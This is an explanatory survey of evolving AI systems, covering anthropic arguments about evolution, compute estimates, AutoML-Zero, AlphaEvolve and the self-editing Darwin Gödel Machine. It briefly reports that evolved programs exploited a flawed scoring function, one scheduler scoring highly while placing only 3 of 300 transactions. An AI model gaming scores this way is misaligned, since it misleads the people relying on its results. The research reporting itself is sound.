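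In the group's much more modest experiment, a teacher network generated images from which a student network learned to recognize the handwritten digits of MNIST. The student learned four times faster than it did from real digits, although the generated images were unrecognizable to people. This shows that generated data can be better for teaching than natural data. But the researchers trained the teacher by gradient descent through the student's whole learning process, toward a fixed goal that they could measure exactly.

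Clune does not know how to score an environment when there is no fixed goal. He suggests, among other options, rewarding environments that agents learn faster after training in earlier ones. This would exclude worlds of pure noise, for example, where nothing learned elsewhere helps. Clune also warns that teaching networks may be able to produce so many environments that searching them all becomes intractable. He suggests limiting the search to worlds that obey the laws of physics. That would leave far fewer candidates and make the agents' skills more relevant to the real world, but the encoding would no longer be Darwin Complete.

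### Natural evolution and selection effects

Natural evolution found general intelligence in an enormous search space without guidance. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two arguments from this fact. The first is that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard, so human engineers will probably solve it by some method. The second is that fast enough computers could get similar results by running evolutionary algorithms. Only the second supports evolutionary search in particular, since the first would hold equally well if engineers succeeded with gradient descent.

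Both arguments assume that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, but its existence on Earth does not establish this. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life, all intelligent observers would find that it had evolved on their own planet, just as they would if it evolved on most planets. This is an observation selection effect, and philosophers disagree about how to reason under it.

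Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You are one of these people and do not yet know your room number.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of whatever group of observers exists. Heads and tails then seem equally likely at first. If you learn that your room is one of the first ten, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because only 1% of the people in the tails case are in those rooms. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence that there are many observers. That makes tails 100 times as likely as heads at first, and the two become equally likely once you learn that your room is one of the first ten.

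The Self-Indication Assumption overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. But it favours this view almost regardless of the biological evidence, which many people would consider a reason to distrust it. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the fact that we evolved is not evidence about whether intelligence evolves easily or rarely, so we need other evidence to decide.

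Some of that evidence comes from other animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses evolved good memories and the ability to use tools, and crows and elephants also evolved impressive abilities separately from humans. Since human observers were bound to find intelligence only in their own ancestry, its appearance in these other lineages suggests that getting from simple nervous systems to fairly complex brains was not extremely hard.

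This evidence covers only part of the evolution of human-level intelligence. All these animals inherited neurons from a shared ancestor, and neurons may have been very hard to evolve. Only the human lineage reached human-level intelligence. That last stage may be hard, or the first species to reach it may prevent others from doing so.

The timing provides more evidence. Call a step in evolution hard if it would normally take longer than the whole period in which the planet is habitable. Suppose that this period is 5.5 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain. Among planets where all of $n$ hard steps happened in time, the share on which the last one came as early as it did on Earth is

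$$\left(\frac{4.4}{5.5}\right)^n.$$

This is 21% for seven steps and about 1% for twenty, so our history is unlikely to have included dozens of hard steps. However, the formula limits only the number of such steps, not their difficulty, so a single step with odds of one in $10^{1000}$ would still fit the timing.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument but do not defeat it. The evidence supports the argument most strongly for the period after nervous systems appeared, which is probably the period most relevant to AI.

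### How much computation evolution used

Even if evolution was not extraordinarily lucky, computers may not be able to match it. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that about $10^{25}$ neurons exist at any time, roughly a tenth of them in insects. They calculated that simulating a billion years of this neural activity in one year would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second, depending on the level of detail. (Their own figures for the computation each neuron requires give about $10^{34}$ for the lower end.) The fastest supercomputer at the time reached $10^{16}$, and they thought even a century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap.

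Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in 2020, in an influential report on when transformative AI might arrive. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation. It assumes that the average ancestor had about as much brainpower as a nematode, a tiny worm, and performed 10,000 operations per second. With $10^{21}$ such creatures alive at any time for $10^{16}$ seconds, the total is

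$$10^{16} \times 10^{21} \times 10^4 = 10^{41} \text{ operations}.$$

A million NVIDIA H100 GPUs would need about three trillion years to perform this many operations. Most of this computation comes from the evolutionary search rather than from learning within a lifetime. Cotra estimated that a human brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second, which adds up to only $10^{24}$ over thirty years.

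Cotra gave this estimate a weight of only 10% in her forecast and treated it as a rough upper limit, because she assumed that human-designed methods are at least as efficient as natural selection. Sempere objects that the estimate includes only the computation done inside brains. A program that learns Go has to keep track of the board as well as run the player, and a simulated evolution would also have to simulate the world that its creatures sense and act on. The extra computation would be negligible for a world as simple as the video game Minecraft, but it could be enormous for a detailed copy of the Earth.

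In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft from a 2023 mentorship programme, Ahuja and Schmidt collected other estimates and added two of their own. They started from the energy the Earth has received from the Sun. Ege Erdil had calculated how much computation this energy could power at the theoretical limit of efficiency. Ahuja and Schmidt instead assumed the efficiency of a human brain or whole human body, which they think is still better than that of the average organism.

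| Basis of the estimate | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Energy from the Sun, at the efficiency of a human body | $2 \times 10^{40}$ |
| Energy from the Sun, at the efficiency of a human brain | $6 \times 10^{40}$ |
| All neurons since the first nervous systems (Cotra) | $10^{41}$ |
| Energy from the Sun, at the theoretical limit (Erdil) | $10^{45}$ |
| Cotra's estimate with an allowance for Earth's luck (Erdil) | Up to $10^{47}$ |
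| Simulation of every molecule on Earth | $10^{60}$ |

The two lowest figures are close to Cotra's, but this does not confirm that $10^{41}$ operations would be enough. The figures are upper limits on how much computation organisms could have done, and a computer might need far more operations to simulate those organisms and their surroundings. Ahuja and Schmidt also tried to work out the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve, but gave up, concluding that such an estimate would rest on speculation about what evolution might need rather than on what it used.

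Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites a 2025 analysis by John Crox, which found that Cotra had underestimated the annual growth in effective compute, a measure that includes improvements in algorithms. Faster growth means any fixed compute target will be reached sooner, but it does not change the estimate of how much computation evolution used.

### Clune's proposal to abstract evolution

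Clune hopes that an algorithm built from evolution's essential ingredients would work without "requiring a planet-sized computer". Two of these ingredients are a variety of niches, each with its own competition, and the ability of a species adapted to one niche to sometimes take over another. MAP-Elites imitates both by keeping the best candidate for each kind of behaviour and letting an altered copy of one candidate replace the candidate kept for a different behaviour. Clune's group used an enhanced version, Go-Explore, to solve Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game on which OpenAI's ES had scored zero. Go-Explore needed a simulator that always responded to the same actions in the same way, and real environments do not.

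There are good reasons to expect that evolving intelligence artificially would take much less computation than simulating natural evolution. Natural evolution had to produce cells and immune systems, which a programmer can leave out. It also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it often selects against intelligence because large brains use a lot of energy. Shulman and Bostrom think that an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning could work better than a realistic one and need less computation. But they could not estimate the total reduction, and wrote that it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

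A million H100s running at full speed for a year would do about $3 \times 10^{28}$ operations. If Cotra's estimate is right, an algorithm would have to be about three trillion times (12 to 13 orders of magnitude) as efficient as natural evolution to finish in that time. An improvement of 25 orders of magnitude would be more than enough, but with only 10, the search would take over 300 years.

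## AutoML-Zero and the evolution of program code

Evolution can make an enormous search space manageable if it can build on partial success. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether evolution could find a learning algorithm this way. It started with empty programs and evolved working ones from basic mathematical operations, including a form of backpropagation. Later systems write far more complicated programs after testing far fewer candidates, because a language model proposes the changes that *AutoML-Zero* made at random. This makes it harder to tell how much of their success comes from evolution.

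### Programs with three functions

Every candidate in AutoML-Zero consists of three functions. Setup runs once and can store starting values, Predict computes an answer from an input, and Learn can change the stored values after it receives the correct answer. To score a candidate, the system runs Setup, alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, and then measures the errors Predict makes on new examples.

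The functions share a small memory for single numbers, vectors and matrices. Each line of code applies one of 65 operations, such as adding two vectors, and stores the result. Real and colleagues chose operations that people typically learn by the end of high school. They left out derivatives, so evolution had to construct gradient descent from simpler parts.

For a linear model, which predicts a weighted sum of its inputs, Learn needs only four lines:

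1. Subtract the prediction from the correct answer to get the error.
2. Multiply the error by a learning rate.
3. Multiply the input vector by the result.
4. Add the new vector to the weights.

Suppose that both weights are 0, the input is (1, 2), the correct answer is 5 and the learning rate is 0.1. The prediction is 0, so the error is 5. Line 2 gives 0.5, line 3 gives (0.5, 1), and line 4 updates the weights to (0.5, 1). The prediction for the same input is now $0.5 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 2.5$, which halves the error. Without line 4, the weights would never change and the other three lines would have no effect.

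Each processor kept a population of 100 to 1,000 programs. In every cycle it picked ten at random, copied the most accurate one, usually mutated the copy, and removed the oldest program in the population. A mutation could insert or delete a line, replace a whole function with random lines, or change one detail of a line, such as where it reads its input. Even the best program eventually aged out of the population, so a lineage survived only if its descendants also scored well.

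The system could test 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each processor core, partly because it recognized programs that made the same predictions as earlier ones. The main image experiment used 10,000 processes, and runs generally lasted five days. At those rates, a five-day run would test 9 to 43 trillion programs.

### The rarity of working programs

Real and colleagues generated programs at random to measure how rare good ones were. On a simple task with eight inputs and a linear rule, about one program in ten million did better than a hand-written linear model trained by gradient descent. They had made the search easier by allowing only the necessary operations and fixing each function's length to match a known solution.

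Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on that task, and its advantage grew as good programs became rarer. On the hardest tasks in this comparison, only about one program in $10^{12}$ was good enough. In a blog post also called *AutoML-Zero*, Real and Liang (2020) report that evolution could be tens of thousands of times faster than random search.

Random search found no solution once the task required a two-layer network. The researchers used "teacher" networks with random weights to label the data. With a single teacher, evolution copied the teacher's weights into the program as constants, so the program had nothing to learn. With 100 teachers, no fixed set of weights worked for all of them, and evolution produced a 14-line program that learned the weights by backpropagation. Its rule for the second layer was only approximate, because it used whether each hidden unit was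 on but not how active it was.

### Results on small images

The next experiments removed most of these restrictions. Predict and Learn could each be any length and use any of 58 operations. The main task was to tell apart two categories of CIFAR-10 photographs, which the researchers had reduced to between 8 and 256 numbers each.

The first useful programs were linear models with fixed weights. Evolution then found a flawed version of gradient descent, soon fixed it, and later improved both the model and its learning rule. In 13 of 20 runs, the final program beat a two-layer network on pairs of categories that the search had not used.

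The best program was neither a linear model nor a standard two-layer network. It added random noise $u$ to the input $x$ in one copy and subtracted it in another, then multiplied the two copies together through a weight matrix:

$$o = (x + u)^\top W (x - u).$$

The evolved algorithm also rescaled each gradient to the same length and made its final predictions with the sum of the weights from every training step, which has the same effect as averaging them. Researchers already knew versions of all these techniques.

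Real and colleagues then tuned the program's constants and tested it on images in their original detail. They gave the hand-designed methods as much computation for tuning as the evolved program had used for discovery and tuning together. The table shows accuracy at telling two categories apart, where guessing would give about 50%.

| Images | Linear model | Two-layer network | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|
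| CIFAR-10 | 77.65% | 82.22% | 84.06% |
| House numbers | 59.58% | 85.14% | 88.12% |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 76.44% | 78.44% | 80.78% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 97.90% | 98.21% | 98.60% |

The gain carried over to images the search had never used, but a two-layer network was a weak baseline by 2020 because convolutional networks were already standard for images. AutoML-Zero could not express convolutional networks.

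Evolution also adapted programs to the amount of training data and time available. Starting from a working two-layer network with only 80 training examples, evolution added noise inside the network in 8 of 30 runs, which can help prevent overfitting. It never did so with 800 examples. When training was short, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that fell over time, compared with 3 of 30 when training was longer.

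### What the designers supplied

AutoML-Zero had much less human guidance than earlier automated searches, but its designers still divided each program into three functions and wrote the loop that presents examples and answers. They also chose the tasks, the score and the operations, including matrix multiplication, and matched the sizes of the vectors and matrices to the input. The basic procedure of making a prediction, comparing it with an answer and adjusting therefore did not have to evolve.

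The programs could not contain loops or call other functions, so evolution had to discover each layer of a network separately. They also handled only one example at a time. The search space was therefore broad but did not contain every learning algorithm. Real and Liang acknowledge that the method had not yet found a fundamentally new algorithm.

AutoML-Zero is still unusually clear evidence that AI could be evolved, because the mutations were random and the search had no gradients or trained model to guide it. Selection alone found and combined the parts of a learning rule, although only for very small problems.

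### Language models as mutation operators

Most random changes to a program break it or do nothing. A language model trained on code can read a program and suggest a change that is likely to leave it able to run and might improve it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Evolution through Large Models, by Lehman and others, as an earlier system that used language models as "intelligent mutation operators".

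Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applied this idea to mathematics and computer engineering. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that a user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program with the editable parts marked, and a function that scores the results. The system then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a parent program and several other programs from the archive.
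2. Put them in a prompt with their scores and ask a language model for an improvement.
3. Apply the model's edits to the parent.
4. Run the new program, with harder tests only if it passes the easier ones.
5. Add promising programs to the archive.

The archive combines ideas from MAP-Elites with islands, which are populations that evolve partly separately. This keeps a variety of programs available as parents, including some that score below the best.

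AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The usual method takes 64, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. The reduction grows for larger matrices, which can be divided repeatedly into blocks and multiplied by the same method. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, five levels of blocks take $48^5$ multiplications instead of $49^5$, about 10% fewer.

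AlphaEvolve evolved a program that used gradient descent to search for multiplication methods, starting from a standard gradient-based optimizer. The winning lineage went through 15 mutations, which added noise, rewarded solutions made of simple numbers, and changed how the optimizer started.

On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing power in Google's data centres, and made part of the software for training Gemini 23% faster, which cut the model's total training time by 1%.

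Novikov and colleagues tested how much evolution contributed by giving the language model the same starting program every time. Results were clearly worse on both problems they tried, matrix multiplication and packing spheres around a central sphere. Using only a small language model also hurt performance on matrix multiplication. These results are averages over three runs.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

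AlphaEvolve improves programs for other tasks, while the Darwin Gödel Machine is an agent that edits its own code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, including Clune, 2025) replaced the proof with tests on programming problems.

The first agent is a short Python program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. At each step, the system chooses a parent from its archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance of being chosen. The parent examines records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The archive keeps every offspring that can still edit code, including those that score worse than their parents.

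To save money, the system first tests each new agent on ten problems, and tests it on more only if it does well enough. On SWE-bench, a set of problems in real Python projects, it tested agents on up to 200 tasks. After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of them, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent had scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot problems used during the search, so some of its apparent gain on those problems came from selecting on a small sample.

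The changes also helped when Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model or the test:

| Test of the agent evolved on SWE-bench | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |

Two ablations did worse than the full system. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon slowed. The other had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one bad change could hold back everything after it. However, the second ablation does not show that a large archive is better than keeping only the best agent. The best agent's ancestry offers some support for the archive, since the score dropped at two points along it before rising again.

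A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents stayed fixed, as did the language model's weights. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by all its descendants. Another 2026 system, Hyperagents, lets agents edit the procedure for making improvements.

### Plausible and implausible code

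Python can express any procedure a computer can carry out, so in principle the Darwin Gödel Machine's search space contains every learning algorithm, but the search can test only the code that the language model writes.

If the model gives each token of a particular 100-token program a probability of 0.9, the chance of writing that program is

$$0.9^{100} \approx 0.000027,$$

or about one in 38,000. Picking each token at random from 1,000 options would make the chance one in $10^{300}$. But if ten of the tokens are so unexpected that the model gives each of them a probability of only 0.001, the chance falls to

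$$0.9^{90} \times 0.001^{10} \approx 8 \times 10^{-35}.$$

The model could still write this program, but almost certainly not in one attempt. Training on human code makes the search practical but unlikely to reach algorithms that look very different from anything people have written. Evolution can partly overcome this if each unusual part is useful when it is added. Successful parts then appear in later prompts, which may make the next one more likely.

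### Tests against simple sampling

If a language model already makes good suggestions, asking it for many independent programs and keeping the best might work as well as evolving them. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared this approach with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem.

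Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. A second simple method, which gave the model randomly chosen earlier programs that had run successfully, did so on six. This method passes code from one round to the next, but it selects only for programs that run, not for high scores. The comparison used one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so small differences may be due to luck.

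The formulation of the problem made more difference than the search method. On a problem about an uncertainty inequality, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all three methods tested by Gideoni and colleagues improved the previous bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

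Token use also affects such comparisons. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that an evolutionary proposal used about six times as many tokens as an independent sample, mainly because the prompt has to include earlier programs. They compared three evolutionary methods with independent sampling on five tasks. The table shows evolution's best score divided by sampling's, so 1.05 means that evolution did 5% better.

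| Task | Same number of programs | Same number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Sending data between cloud regions | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Scheduling transactions | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| Scheduling language-model requests | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The Heilbronn problem asks for an arrangement of points in which the smallest triangle is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think evolution did well on it because repeated edits kept improving a good program. On the other tasks, evolution had little advantage even before they adjusted for cost. A small percentage gain can still matter, as it did in Google's data centres. Evolution was also still improving when the comparison ended, while sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks, so a larger budget might widen the gap.

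Correcting the scores had a much larger effect than counting tokens. One evolved scheduler seemed five times as good as the best independent sample, but it had placed only 3 of 300 transactions. After the researchers excluded such programs, the advantage fell to 2%. Selection is good at finding mistakes in a scoring function because a program that exploits one gets a high score and many descendants.

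The ranking of methods can also depend on the number of runs. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), the same group found that one evolutionary method ranked last of three on the cloud task when each method had a single run, but first when each had forty.

Other experiments favour evolution. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compares methods for writing programs that control mobile networks, with 64 proposals per run. All three evolutionary versions kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few attempts. However, the comparison did not control for token use, which probably favoured evolution.

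*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) presents a method between the two approaches. It keeps only the best program found so far, asks a language model for up to 512 separate edits to it, and replaces it if one of them scores at least as well. It has no archive or other mechanism for preserving variety. The method set a record among published methods for packing 26 circles into a square, beating the previous best only in the eighth decimal place. It also did better than repeated sampling on Erdős's minimum-overlap problem, but not significantly better on a problem about sets of whole numbers.

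Beck and colleagues present this method as a simple alternative to evolutionary systems, but also call it a simple evolutionary algorithm. It has variation, inheritance and selection, so its success is evidence against complicated archives rather than against evolution.

### The contribution of evolution

Surprisingly little accumulates over an evolutionary run. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of 100 steps each, from four systems. The best program was typically only six generations removed from the starting program on mathematical problems, and four on programming contests. About 30% of the lines that the language models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage.

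Much of the late progress on the mathematical problems came from adjusting numerical constants. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from partway through various runs and tuned their constants with a standard optimizer, using only 24 tests each. Of the 15 tuned programs they compared with the final best score from the same run, 13 matched or beat it. When they repeated the prompts that had led to new best programs, the language model wrote different programs that typically recovered 76% of the original score. A single good prompt was therefore often enough to recover much of the score, but it contained earlier programs that evolution had helped to produce.

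People also contributed more than a starting program and a score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

The language model's contribution is harder to separate from evolution's. Gradient descent trained the model on a vast amount of human writing and code, so its mutations draw on techniques people had already discovered. The Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements included more precise file editing, trying a problem several times and using another model to choose the best attempt, all of which a programmer might suggest. Evolution tested these ideas and combined the ones that worked. The final agent solved far more problems with the same language model, but this does not show that random variation could have produced the ideas.

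A more direct test would keep the archive, scoring and budget the same and replace the language model with random edits. AlphaEvolve's comparison with a smaller model is a partial version of this test, and it suggests that the quality of the mutations matters. AutoML-Zero gives a rough idea of how many more candidates a search needs without a language model. It needed trillions of random candidates to find a program slightly better than a two-layer network. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples from a language model, although it starts with a working program.
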